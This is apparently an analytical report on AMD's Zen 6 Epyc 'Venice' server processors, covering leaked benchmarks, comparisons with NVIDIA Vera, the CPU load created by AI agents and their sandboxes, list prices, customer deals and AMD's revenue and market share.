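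The evidence for a 24 percent IPC gain is weak. Other reports that week put the gain at 15 percent, although only one Venice result was available. The Venice core scored 2,847, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Brutális teljesítménnyel tűnt fel az AMD Zen 6* (2026). At the same clock speed, a Zen 5 core would have to score about 2,300 for the gain to be 24 percent, or about 2,480 for it to be 15 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which Zen 5 result is the baseline.

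The two machines also differed in ways that affect the score:

- **Cache.** The 9700X has 32 MB of L3 cache, while a core in the 9996 shares 128 MB. A test that needs 50 MB of data would fit in the Venice cache but not in the Ryzen's. Part of the 24 percent may come from this difference.
- **Memory delay.** Desktop processors usually get data from main memory sooner than large server processors do. Slowing the Ryzen down to match the 9996 also made each memory access cost fewer cycles. A delay of 80 nanoseconds lasts 440 cycles at 5.5 GHz but only about 330 at 4.1 GHz. Both effects help the Ryzen, so they may hide some of Zen 6's improvement.
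- **Actual clock speed.** The leaked result lists a boost clock of 4.12 GHz. If the core ran at a different speed for part of the test, the IPC estimate is wrong by the same proportion.

The cache advantage may be smaller than it looks because the 128 MB on each CCD is reportedly split into two 64 MB parts, according to Tom's Hardware. Outside testers could check this by timing reads from increasingly large sets of data. If the delay jumps at 64 MB instead of 128 MB, a program running on one core has fast access to only half of the die's cache.

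The leaked test ran one core at about 4.1 GHz, but the 9996's base clock is only 2.55 GHz, so even an accurate single-core figure would be a poor guide to the chip's performance under heavy load.

Earlier leaks are even weaker evidence of speed. Before the launch, six results from Venice engineering samples appeared on OpenBenchmarking, a public site for test results. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 'Venice' ES chips break cover* counted at least three processors among them, with up to 192 cores. The listings correctly indicated 32 cores per CCD. But engineering samples often run at provisional clock speeds with unfinished firmware, so their scores don't predict those of the chips on sale.

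### Why some programs gain little

The leaked 9996 scored 68,427 with all its cores available, according to HardverFokusz.hu. That is only 24 times its single-core score, although the processor has 256 cores. Lower clock speeds explain only part of this, because 256 fully used cores at 2.55 GHz would still do about 158 times the work of one core at 4.12 GHz.

By Amdahl's law, a program that runs 24 times as fast on 256 cores as on one is about 96 percent parallel, if clock speed stays the same. The extra cores alone would make such a program only about 3 percent faster than on Turin.

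The Tom's Hardware benchmarks cover SPEC, Python, memory, compression, rendering, Java, databases, scientific computing and compilation. The factors that limit performance differ between these tests. The estimates below are inferred from the specifications and from how such software usually works, not taken from test scores.

The standard version of Python runs only one thread of a program's own code at a time, so a single script can't use the extra cores. It can benefit from the 9996's higher boost clock, 4.1 GHz compared with 3.7 GHz for the Epyc 9965. Combined with 20 percent more IPC, that would make the script run about a third faster. A server that runs hundreds of separate scripts could gain much more.

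**Compression.** A single large file is harder to divide among cores than a batch of separate files, because a compressor saves space by finding repetitions of earlier data. If it splits the file into 1,024 independent blocks, it can't find repetitions between blocks, so the compressed file is larger. Some compressors therefore limit how many threads they use.

**Rendering.** Each part of an image can usually be calculated separately, which suits a processor with many cores. But the program must first load and organise the scene, which is less parallel. Suppose a Turin server spends 4 seconds preparing a scene and 12 seconds drawing it. If Venice draws 1.81 times as fast but prepares the scene only 1.33 times as fast, the total falls from 16 to 9.6 seconds, a 66 percent gain in speed. 512 cores can draw test scenes made for smaller computers so quickly that preparation takes most of the time.

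A compiler can work on thousands of source files at once, but a linker then has to join the results into one program. The linker can't start its main work until the last file is compiled, and it usually uses only some of the cores.

Threads in Java programs and databases often share data, and a thread may have to lock a record while changing it. More threads mean more waiting for locks. In a two-socket server, the lock may also have to move between processors. Administrators can avoid much of this by running several smaller copies of the program, as AMD did in its later web-server test.

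**Scientific computing.** Simulations that do a lot of arithmetic on each number they load benefit from more and faster cores. Those that mostly read large arrays, change each value slightly and write it back depend on memory bandwidth. With ordinary memory modules, they would run at most about 67 percent faster than on Turin, unless more of their data fits in Venice's larger cache.

Older software can also have fixed limits. Windows, for example, divides a computer's threads into groups of up to 64, and some older programs use only one group. On a server with 1,024 threads, such a program would leave at least 960 idle.

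A two-socket test makes these problems worse. AMD ran its July application tests on single processors, so no data had to cross the slower link between sockets. A program that spreads one task over all 512 cores in a two-socket server has to use that link.

### The 96-core model against Vera

The 9686F is a closer match for Vera than the 9996 is, because it has 96 cores and Vera has 88. If the cores were equally fast, the 9686F would have a 9 percent lead. AMD claims that each Venice core does 1.2 times the work of a Vera core on SPECrate 2026. The Tom's Hardware result supports AMD's claim that its 96-core processor is faster than Vera.

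Phoronix's earlier tests also make this result plausible, since Vera led the 64-core Epyc 9575F by only 10 percent in them. The 9686F has 50 percent more cores than that Turin model, a newer core design and at least the same top clock speed.

The results depend heavily on the mix of tests, however. NVIDIA reports that Vera was 1.5 times as fast overall as a 128-core x86 processor in the same tests. This was presumably Intel's Xeon 6980P, since HotHardware notes that Phoronix's comparison left out AMD's 128-core model. Together, the two averages imply that the 64-core Epyc was about 1.36 times as fast as that processor, which has twice as many cores. On SPECrate 2026, by contrast, AMD's figures put Vera only about 6 percent ahead of the Xeon.

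The likely reason is that many of Phoronix's tests couldn't keep 128 cores busy, which would put the 9996 at a disadvantage. A buyer who runs similar programs might get better results from the 9686F, despite its much lower core count.

For example, NVIDIA says that Vera compiled the Linux kernel twice as fast per core as the 128-core processor. Vera has 88 cores, so the whole chip was about 1.4 times as fast (2 × 88/128). The per-core figure may exaggerate the difference between the cores, because a processor with more cores has more of them idle when the work can't be divided further.

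The 9686F has a default power limit of 500 W, while AMD's comparison assumes 450 W for each Vera. The 9686F therefore has to be more than 11 percent faster than Vera to do more work per watt of rated power.

### AMD's claims beside outside results

| AMD's claim | Outside evidence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Two 9996s do 1.79 times the work of two Epyc 9965s on SPECrate 2017 | Up to 1.93 times the previous generation's performance (Tom's Hardware) | Consistent, but compares an average with a maximum |
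| A 96-core Venice does 1.2 times as much work per core as Vera | The 9686F beats Vera (Tom's Hardware) | Supports the direction of the claim |
| Zen 6c has 27 percent higher IPC than Zen 5 | 15 or 24 percent, from one leaked Geekbench result (Tom's Hardware) | Weak support for a gain, but not for its size |
| The 9996 handles 1.5 times as many replayed agent sessions as the 9965 | Tests of Python, databases and compilation (Tom's Hardware) | Covers some of the tools agents use, but not whole sessions |
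| A 100 kW rack of Venice does 3.3 times the work of a rack of Vera | Benchmarks of individual systems (Tom's Hardware) | Doesn't test a rack |

### What later tests need to measure

Power use under sustained load is one of the most important things left to measure. The 9996's power limit is 20 percent higher than that of the Turin-generation Epyc 9965, so it has to do more than 20 percent more work to be more efficient relative to its power limit. By that measure, a program that gains 93 percent does about 61 percent more work per watt, one that gains 50 percent does 25 percent more, and one that gains 18 percent does slightly less.

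Power limits are only a rough guide to how much power a server uses. To find the actual figure, a tester would need to measure power at the wall, including memory and fans, while the server runs at full load for hours. Short benchmarks can overstate sustained speed because a processor may run faster until its heat sink warms up. Compiling the Linux kernel takes a fast server about 20 seconds, which may be too short to show the slowdown.

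Most server benchmarks measure how much work a machine finishes, so response time needs separate tests. A customer waiting for a web page cares about the slowest step. If 1 percent of database requests take unusually long and a page needs 50 independent requests, about 39 percent of pages will include at least one slow request. A processor with more cores can complete more requests in total without making these delays less common.

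Someone other than AMD also needs to repeat the agent tests. Tom's Hardware observed in July that AMD had chosen its first benchmarks for the 9996 around AI agents, although many of those programs have other uses. An outside tester could record sessions from different agents and replay them on Venice, Turin, Xeon and Vera. Measuring both how many sessions finish and how long each takes would show whether a fully loaded 9996 slows down individual agents.

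Customers who rent Venice from a cloud provider will need results from rented machines, because a test of a whole two-socket server can't show how part of one performs when other customers are using the rest heavily. Cloud customers usually get only part of a processor and share its memory bandwidth. Providers also often sell each thread as a separate virtual CPU, so a machine with 32 virtual CPUs may have only 16 physical cores.

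## How much CPU work AI agents create

AMD promotes Venice on its speed and on the argument that AI agents need far more CPU capacity than chatbots. Studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that agents create more CPU work. That work takes up from about a tenth of a request's running time to nearly all of it, depending mainly on the tools the agent uses.

### The path of one request

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent why orders fell in one region last week. A program called the harness runs the agent. It sends text to the model, and the model writes tool calls, which are short pieces of text that each name a program to run and give its inputs. The harness runs those programs and adds each result to the next prompt.

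| Step | Main processor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the prompt | CPU | A web server accepts the request. The harness adds instructions and splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads. |
| First model call | GPU | The model asks for the company's sales notes. |
| Retrieval | CPU | A search program compares the request with an index of documents in memory. |
| Second model call | GPU | The model reads the notes and writes a database query. |
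| Database query | CPU | The database server finds the orders and adds them up. |
| Third model call | GPU | The model writes a short Python program to compare the weeks. |
| Code in a sandbox | CPU | The harness starts a sandbox, runs the program there and collects the output. |
| Last model call | GPU | The model writes the answer, and a CPU passes it on to the manager. |

Within one request, the CPU and GPU mostly take turns. Operators run many requests at once so that both have work.

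Real agents often repeat this loop more times. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 2 or 3 rounds for questions answered from a document index, 6 to 14 for web searches and 7 to 37 for coding tasks.

AMD's July application tests covered every stage except the main model call, but they measure how much work a full processor can do rather than how much CPU work each request creates.

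### Three jobs for the CPU

AMD says CPUs do three jobs in agent systems: running the agents, feeding the GPUs, and running the business services that agents use. AMD argues in its white paper that these workloads need different Epyc 9006 models.

AI agents need CPUs to run their harness and sandboxes. Most of this work is small, separate programs, so it suits the 256-core models. The 400 W Epyc 9956 is a better fit for sandboxes that often sit idle, and the 600 W Epyc 9996 for those that compute steadily.

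The host CPU supplies accelerators with data. If the next batch is late, an expensive GPU sits idle, so the speed of each core matters more than the number of cores. Preparing text can also cause delays. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement in which splitting text into tokens took up to 49 percent of the wait for a model's first token. That model had 32 billion parameters and had already stored the results for the start of its prompt, so the GPU had little left to do. The high-frequency Epyc 9686F and 9586F suit this job, as will Verano in 2027.

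The business services are databases, caches and search systems, many of which companies ran before they had agents. A 64-core or 96-core model suits a database licensed per core, while a large group of web servers can use the 192-core or 256-core models. Smaller companies may do best to wait for the SP8 models.

### How long the tools take

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for five kinds of agent on two computers. One had a 64-core Intel Xeon CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other had Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the H200. Two of the five authors work for Intel, which benefits if buyers see the CPU as the bottleneck.

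Choi and colleagues, from Korea University and Microsoft Research Asia, ran the tools on 24 virtual CPUs of an older Epyc and called Google's Gemini 3 Flash over the internet. Park, Liu and colleagues used a 96-core server with one Nvidia H100 for *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026). Their co-authors include employees of AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Ant Group. *AgentCgroup* (2026) covers coding agents on 144 tasks.

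| Workload | Share of request time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search of a 115 GB document collection | 81–89% in retrieval | Raj and colleagues |
| Calculating the shapes of large molecules | 85–88% in the tool | Raj and colleagues |
| Questions answered from a Wikipedia index | 62% in retrieval | Choi and colleagues |
| Coding | 25–38% in tools with the slower GPU, up to 65% with the faster one | Raj and colleagues |
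| Coding | 39% in tools | Choi and colleagues |
| Coding and research | 13–48% in tools | Park and colleagues |
| Coding | 13–24% in tools, 31–48% in start-up | *AgentCgroup* |
| Web search | 10.5% in local tools, 49% waiting for websites and search services | Choi and colleagues |

The highest retrieval figures are partly due to Raj and colleagues' use of exact search, which compares each question with every entry in the collection. An approximate index, which checks only a small part of the collection, would need much less CPU time. Many production systems use approximate indexes, as AMD did in its own similarity-search test.

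The two coding results from Raj and colleagues show how a faster GPU raises the CPU's share of the time. If tools take 38 percent of a request's time and the model runs twice as fast, the tools' share rises to 55 percent, even though the CPU does the same work. The second computer also had a different CPU, so the faster GPU may not explain the whole rise to 65 percent.

The time an agent spends outside the model isn't always CPU time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Alibaba and ByteDance, tested ten agent applications. In five of them, tools and other components took at least as much time as the model. For an agent that operates a computer through its screen, a virtual desktop took over 70 percent of the time. For an agent that does machine-learning research, experiments took 90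 percent, but many of them ran on GPUs.

### Much of the CPU's time is waiting

A tool can run for a minute but use a core for only a few seconds. In the coding tests by Choi and colleagues, tools ran for 39 percent of each request, and CPU use averaged 22 percent of one core over the whole request. A running tool therefore used a little over half a core on average. The corresponding averages were 86 percent of a core for retrieval and 14 percent for web search.

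Park and colleagues found that sandbox CPUs were idle more than 80 percent of the time, but less than 20 percent of the time during tool calls. They saw similar short bursts of CPU use in records from about 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform. AMD employees co-wrote the study, but their ties give little reason to doubt a result that works against AMD's sales case.

Some long tool calls involve no computing. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) lists waiting for a person's approval and waiting for another agent among the reasons a tool call can last for minutes.

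Adiletta and colleagues, at Brown University, offer a way to estimate the waiting. They recorded an AI model's responses to 39 programming tasks and replayed them on an eight-core part of an Intel desktop processor at different clock speeds. They subtracted the simulated GPU time. For a single agent, the median task took 12.05 seconds at 2.5 GHz and 10.28 seconds at 5.5 GHz. Suppose that computing time shrinks in proportion to clock speed f and waiting time w stays the same:

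time = w + k/f

The two measurements then give k ≈ 8.1, so at 2.5 GHz computing took about 3.2 of the 12 seconds, or 27 percent. The rest was waiting, for example for disks or the network. Slow main memory wasn't the main cause of the waiting, because halving the memory's data rate changed a single agent's median time by only about 1 percent. With eight agents running at once, the same calculation gives a computing share of 47 percent.

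A cloud company can use the idle time by putting more sandboxes on a processor than it has cores, but memory makes this harder. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that an agent waiting for a remote model uses no CPU time but must keep its memory to preserve its state.

### Training agents also needs CPUs

Companies train coding agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task many times, a CPU runs the resulting code against tests, and the training program rewards the attempts that pass. This can require thousands of sandboxes running at once.

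*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that Amazon built to create sandboxes for training runs. In two weeks, the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 runs, or about 25,000 per run. Up to 11,858 were in use at once.

*Beyond Energy* (2026) allots 1.5 threads and 12 GB of memory to each agent's sandbox, based on observed use. If Amazon's sandboxes needed the same, the peak would take about 17,800 threads, or the capacity of 35 Epyc 9996 processors. It would also take 142 TB of memory, or about 4 TB per processor. A 9996 with sixteen 64 GB modules has only 1 TB, enough for 85 such sandboxes, which would use a quarter of its threads.

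But memory needs vary widely. Chang and colleagues measured a median peak of 0.8 GB per sandbox but a maximum of 28 GB, during compilation and testing. At 0.8 GB, the same 1 TB would hold more than 1,200 sandboxes, and the cores would probably run out before the memory did.

Too few CPUs can slow down training. *ARL-Tangram* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, reports that each training step took longer when a job's outside resources, meaning those beyond the main training GPUs, were halved. It also reports that coding jobs used their sandboxes for only 47 percent of the time they had them reserved. The paper's scheduler lends resources for one action at a time instead of for a whole task, which cut the outside resources by up to 71.2 percent. Xiaomi has used the scheduler to train its MiMo models.

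### From one-to-four to one-to-one

AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* states that chatbot servers had one CPU for every four to eight GPUs. AMD's Lisa Su has said the ratio is now "getting closer to a one-to-one configuration", according to TweakTown's *AMD CEO Lisa Su backs CPUs in Agentic AI debate*. She said the change was "very hard to call exactly" and that large numbers of agents could require more CPUs than GPUs. The one-to-one ratio is a forecast, although people sometimes repeat it as a measurement.

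Some of the apparent shift in the ratio could come from counting more of the data centre. According to Su, the old ratio covered CPUs that served primarily as host nodes, in the same servers as the GPUs. The new one also includes CPUs that run agents, which may be in other racks. Chatbot companies also had databases and web servers, but the old ratio excluded the CPUs that ran them.

The ratio of CPUs to GPUs also doesn't reflect how many cores each CPU has. One 64-core CPU for every GPU is a one-to-one ratio, and one 256-core Venice for every four GPUs is one-to-four, but both provide 64 CPU cores per GPU.

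The ratio of CPUs to GPUs in AMD's own racks varies widely with what the rack is for. Helios, which is mainly for training and running models, has one Venice for every four GPUs. *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Helion, a rack for agents, has up to 32,768 CPU cores and 16 GPUs. With 256-core processors, that would be eight CPUs per GPU. A customer could reach almost any overall ratio by buying different numbers of each rack.

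Independent figures are just as scattered:

| System | CPU cores | GPUs | Cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production system used to test SwarmX, an agent scheduler | Nearly 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Nearly 1,000 |
| Research server of Park and colleagues | 96 | 1 | 96 |
| Coding-agent training, sandboxes only | 32 | 8 | 4 |

Adiletta and colleagues give the SwarmX figures. The training example comes from *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), where 32 cores were enough to run 128 sandboxes at a time. The server had 184 cores in total, or 23 per GPU. These examples support the idea that some agent systems need many more CPU cores than a chatbot does, but they can't confirm a move to one CPU per GPU. Confirming it would take counts of installed CPUs and GPUs across many data centres, made the same way in different years.

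Su also said, according to Wccftech, that CPUs will take up a larger percentage of each gigawatt of computing that customers install. That claim would be easier to check, because measuring power instead of counting processors avoids treating a 64-core CPU and a 256-core CPU as equal.

### How many cores keep one GPU busy

A GPU works on many model calls at once. Suppose it handles 32 at a time and each takes 4 seconds, so it finishes 8 calls a second. Each one leads to a tool call that needs 2 seconds of work from one core. The tools then keep 8 × 2 = 16 cores busy on average. Because the work comes in bursts, the operator plans for cores to be busy only half the time, and therefore needs 32. The general formula is

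cores per GPU = calls finished per second × core-seconds per tool call / share of time the cores are busy

All the inputs in the next table are assumptions, and the cores are busy half the time in each case.

| Case | Calls per second | Core-seconds per tool call | Cores per GPU | GPUs per 256-core Venice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 2 | 32 | 8 |
| Tools need three times the work | 8 | 6 | 96 | 2.7 |
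| Model runs twice as fast | 16 | 2 | 64 | 4 |
| Both changes | 16 | 6 | 192 | 1.3 |
| Tools mostly wait | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 32 |
| Large model spread over eight GPUs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

Slower tools require more CPU cores only if the extra time is spent computing rather than waiting, for example for a slow website. Faster models also require more cores, because each GPU then produces more tool calls per second. If models get faster while tools stay the same, AMD's argument becomes stronger.

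The last row assumes that eight GPUs together handle the same 32 calls in 4 seconds. Larger models can therefore shift the ratio in the opposite direction. Raj and colleagues tested no models with more than 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to larger ones.

A more realistic estimate uses measurements by Choi and colleagues, whose coding agents spent about 61 percent of their time in model calls. At that rate, keeping 32 calls in progress would take about 52 agents. At 0.22 cores each, they would keep about 12 cores busy.

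| Workload | Agents needed for 32 model calls at once | Average cores per agent | Cores per GPU, busy half the time | GPUs per 256-core processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 52 | 0.22 | 23 | 11 |
| Web search | 79 | 0.14 | 22 | 12 |
| Retrieval | 84 | 0.86 | 145 | 1.8 |

Venice would need fewer cores than the older Epyc that Choi and colleagues used, because its cores are faster. The calculation also leaves out the host CPU and any databases on other servers. Even so, the estimates for coding and web-search agents are far from one 256-core processor per GPU, and only the estimate for retrieval is close.

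### When more cores don't help

Choi and colleagues also tested giving the tools more CPU capacity. With a new request every two seconds, going from 2 to 8 cores made retrieval requests 13 times as fast, because two cores were far too few. Coding requests became 1.88 times as fast, but only 1.09 times as fast when the model took three times as long to respond. Web searches became only 4 percent faster.

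Other parts of the server can run out before the cores do. One coding test wrote so much data that the disk was near its limit even at the lowest request rate. AMD acknowledges in its white paper that many agent tasks are "I/O-bound", meaning they wait for disks, networks or other services.

Better software can also reduce the need for cores. When too many tools run at once, they slow each other down. Choi and colleagues capped the number of tools running at once at the number of cores, which made retrieval 3.2 times as fast on average. The same cap made coding requests take 2.8 times as long, because tools that were mostly waiting kept others from starting. Raj and colleagues got 1.7 times as many web requests through a busy server by limiting how many it handled at once.

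Caching avoids some work. In records from one search application, Chang and colleagues found that agents repeated queries so often that 27 percent of the distinct queries accounted for 67 percent of all search calls. Caching the results removed 35 percent of the redundant calls.

Other savings are harder to get. Park and colleagues calculated that shutting down a sandbox after every tool call would cut the cost of running it by 65 percent. But at Amazon's prices, saving and restoring its state each time would raise the total bill to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. Companies may also run more agents if each one is cheaper, so better software won't necessarily reduce the number of CPUs they buy.

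### A few dense processors or many smaller ones

Agents' tools are mostly ordinary Linux programs, which run on almost any server CPU, so a company with spare capacity on older servers could start by running them on those. Venice is a general server processor that happens to suit agents. AMD rejects the idea that rivals designed CPUs especially for agents. Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP and chief Zen architect rebuke claims* quotes the company as saying it "didn't magically know four years ago" that agents would become important.

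Adiletta and colleagues found that going from one core to four made a single agent at most 5 percent faster. An agent therefore gains little from having a large processor to itself, and operators can easily spread agents over many small ones.

Dense processors let agents share cores more efficiently. If each agent needs one core for a random 20 percent of the time, n agents keep an average of 0.2n cores busy, with a standard deviation (the typical variation around the average) of √(0.16n). If the operator leaves room for three standard deviations above the average, a 64-core processor can serve about 229 agents, and four such processors can serve about 916. One 256-core processor can serve about 1,080, or 18 percent more, because bursts of work even out better across a larger group. The advantage shrinks if agents become busy at the same time, as they may in training.

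Smaller processors, however, have faster cores. The 64-core Epyc 9586F has a base clock of 3.75 GHz, compared with 2.55 GHz for the 9996. In the Brown University tests with eight agents at once, raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 4.5 GHz made the median task 30 percent faster. Four 9586F processors also have four times as many memory channels as one 9996, but they use up to 2,000 W instead of 600 W. The 9996 makes more sense for a company that runs thousands of agents and can tolerate slightly slower tasks, but the faster cores may be worth the extra power when someone is waiting for each answer.

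Adiletta and colleagues' results also leave it unclear how much agents would benefit from Venice's second thread per core. With four agents on four cores, giving each agent both threads of its core increased the median task time from 11.1 to 12.2 seconds. This doesn't contradict AMD's estimate of the gain from a second thread, because each core had only one agent to run. An operator would need to test whether two agents sharing a core finish enough extra work to make up for each running more slowly.

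According to analysts interviewed in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026), moving agents away from the GPUs to separate CPU racks could keep the GPUs busier, but the extra network traffic might cancel some of the savings. Chang and colleagues found that a single agent session can move tens of megabytes between its parts, so a rack that runs thousands of sessions at once needs a fast network as well as many cores.

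## Prices, buyers, supply and rivals

AMD lists the 256-core Epyc 9996 at $14,904, within one percent of the launch price of Turin's 192-core Epyc 9965. The price per core has fallen from about $77 to $58. The largest buyers negotiate their own prices, which they and AMD keep private.

### List prices

AMD's price list covers 31 processors for the SP7 and SP8 sockets. The table includes several prices from TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026).

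| Processor | Socket | Cores | List price | Price per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 9996 (600 W) and 9956 (400 W) | SP7 | 256 | $14,904 | $58 |
| Epyc 9756 | SP7 | 128 | $12,498 | $98 |
| Epyc 9746 | SP8 | 128 | $11,679 | $91 |
| Epyc 9556 | SP7 | 64 | $8,008 | $125 |
| Epyc 9106 | SP8 | 8 | $700 | $88 |
| Epyc 9965 (Turin, at launch) | SP5 | 192 | about $14,800 | $77 |

AMD's prices favour the largest models. The two 256-core models cost the same, $2,406 more than the 128-core 9756, or about $19 for each extra core. Of the two, the 9996 has a 50 percent higher base clock, but it uses more electricity and needs more cooling.

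Customers who need only one processor per server can save money by buying models whose names end in P, which work only in single-socket servers. The 32-core Epyc 9356P costs 26 percent less than the ordinary version, but the 128-core 9736P costs only 6 percent less.

Cache is expensive. Of two 16-core chips, the Epyc 9176F costs more than three times as much as the 9116, and has four times the L3 cache and a higher clock speed. The 9176F can still be a good deal for a company that pays for its database software by the core.

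According to AMD's SPECrate 2017 figures, the 9996 does 1.5 to 1.8 times as much work as the 9965, depending on how well the Turin server is tuned. At list prices, this cuts the processor cost of a given amount of work by 33 to 44 percent. The saving on a whole server depends on the price of its other parts, especially memory.

### Why large buyers pay other prices

TechSpot wrote on 30 September that AMD had not finalised its prices. EconoTimes found the flagship 9996 still listed at $14,904 on 5 November, five days before general availability.

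The list price is the price per processor in an order of 1,000. Most small companies never pay it directly, because they buy finished servers at prices set by manufacturers such as Dell. A cloud company that wants hundreds of thousands of processors negotiates a multi-year supply deal with AMD, and may ask for a custom model or buy GPUs in the same deal.

AMD has room to negotiate on price. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 400 dies the size of a Zen 6c CCD. If 85 percent of them are usable, one wafer supplies the core dies for about 42 of the 256-core processors. Press reports put the price of an N2 wafer at around $30,000, so the core dies in a 9996 would cost roughly $700. AMD also has to pay for the I/O dies, packaging, testing and years of design work. Across all its products, it kept 54 percent of its third-quarter revenue after production costs, according to Blackwood (2026) in *AMD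 reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*.

Some of AMD's biggest customers have financial ties to it. OpenAI and Meta hold warrants that let them buy AMD shares for almost nothing if they meet purchase targets and other conditions. A customer that receives shares this way in effect pays less than the invoiced price for its hardware. AMD has also invested $1 billion in Meta's latest share offering and committed $5 billion to Anthropic (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). These agreements mainly concern GPUs, but the racks that hold the GPUs also contain Venice processors. Orders from these companies are therefore weaker evidence that Venice beat its rivals on merit than orders from customers without such ties.

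### Delivered, previewed and promised

| Who | What | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Server makers, including Supermicro | SP7 servers | Shipping |
| Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle | Helios racks with Venice host CPUs | First racks running |
| Microsoft | Azure HDv2 virtual machines | Preview |
| Oracle | Compute E7 instances | Upcoming |
| Server makers | Helion racks for agents | First systems due by the end of 2026 |
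| EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body | LUMI-AI supercomputer | Planned for the second half of 2027 |

AMD recorded its first Venice revenue before the end of September. In November, Supermicro (2026) announced that it was shipping Epyc 9006 servers for cloud companies, scientific computing and AI agents. Lisa Su says in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) that server makers have committed to more than 240 Venice platforms, 20 percent more than for Turin. A platform is a server design that a manufacturer plans to sell, so the number measures how much choice buyers have, not how many servers they have ordered.

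AI companies were running Venice before it was generally available. Each Helios rack has 18 Epyc 9G76 processors with 96 cores each, and Su said on 3 November that five customers had brought their first racks online. *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026) identifies Meta's racks as Helios, but Wheatley calls them Helion, which is AMD's separate design for agents.

Microsoft has previewed its HDv2 machines, which each have more than 500 physical cores and 3.8 TB of memory, so one machine takes up nearly all of a two-processor server. *Accelerating AI Data Processing, HPC, and Agentic Workloads with Azure HDv2* (2026) presents them first as a way to collect and clean data for training AI models. Their memory runs at 8,800 MT/s. With all 16 channels filled, that gives each Venice processor about 1,126 GB/s, 31 percent less than its maximum. HDv2 customers should therefore not expect the results AMD got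 with its fastest memory.

Su told investors that cloud companies were installing Venice in the fourth quarter and planned to offer it to customers in early 2027. A Helion rack without GPUs has room for 144 Venice chips, which together can run 73,728 threads. At list price, the processors alone would cost about $2.1 million.

Most AI companies' agreements with AMD specify GPUs or whole racks rather than CPUs. Anthropic's covers up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs in Helios racks, which include Venice. But Microsoft's July agreement covers Venice CPUs as well as Helios, according to Sweezy (2026) in *AMD Scores Major Azure AI Win With New Microsoft Infrastructure Deal*. Meta became a lead customer for Venice under its February 2026 agreement.

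Host CPUs for AI racks make up a small share of the server CPUs sold. If a Helios rack and its cooling use 250 kW, Anthropic's 2 gigawatts would power 8,000 racks with 144,000 Venice processors. The industry shipped 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Peddie (2026), in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined*. Very large sales of Venice would therefore have to come from cloud companies, ordinary businesses and, if AMD's forecasts are right, agent racks.

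New AI systems don't always use the newest CPU. OpenAI chose Turin as the host for its first custom AI chips. Google also chose it for its TPU 8tx, a system announced the same week Venice became generally available. Peddie reports AMD's claim that more than ten large cloud companies and AI laboratories use Epyc hosts, but that count includes older generations.

### AMD's sales and market share

AMD's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Its data centre segment, which sells both Epyc CPUs and Instinct GPUs, nearly doubled to $8.5 billion. Su said server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled.

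Venice can't have contributed much to this growth, because the quarter ended on 26 September, more than six weeks before general availability. AMD (2026) reported that data centre revenue had already more than doubled in the second quarter, before it had shipped any Venice processors for revenue.

AMD doesn't publish its server CPU revenue, but it expected revenue from data centre AI products to overtake that from server CPUs in the fourth quarter, according to a Chinese translation of the earnings call in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). This implies that server CPUs supplied at least about half of the data centre segment's third-quarter revenue, or $4.3 billion.

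*AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD's share of server processors was 35.5 percent in the third quarter, according to Mercury Research, a firm that tracks CPU shipments. Applying that share to Peddie's count gives about 2.9 million AMD server processors, with average revenue of roughly $1,500 to $3,000 each. The range is approximate because the two firms may count differently. Even its top end is a fifth of the 9996's list price. Smaller and older models probably explain most of this difference, so the average can't be used to work out the discount a buyer gets on a 9996.

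AMD's average revenue per server processor has been rising, however. Mercury put AMD's server share at 27.8 percent a year earlier, and industry-wide unit sales of server CPUs rose by 20 percent over the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. These figures mean that AMD shipped about 53 percent more server processors. Since its server revenue more than doubled, revenue per processor must have risen by at least 30 percent. Customers were buying larger models, paying higher prices, or both.

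AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter. Intel expects $15 to $16 billion, so AMD could outsell it for the first time. AMD also expects its server revenue to double in 2027. Three months earlier, it had forecast growth of more than 70 percent. AMD hasn't said how much of the growth will come from Venice.

Sales are poor evidence of a processor's speed. *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel's data centre revenue grew by a record 59 percent in the second quarter. The Xeons Intel was selling do about half the work of a 9996 in AMD's benchmarks, but a company can sell more of a slower chip when demand for all server CPUs is rising. Buyers also choose a processor because it is available, their software already runs on it or they have a long-term contract. Orders for Venice show that customers expect it to be useful, but many ordered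 it before they could test a finished system.

### Wafers, processors and memory

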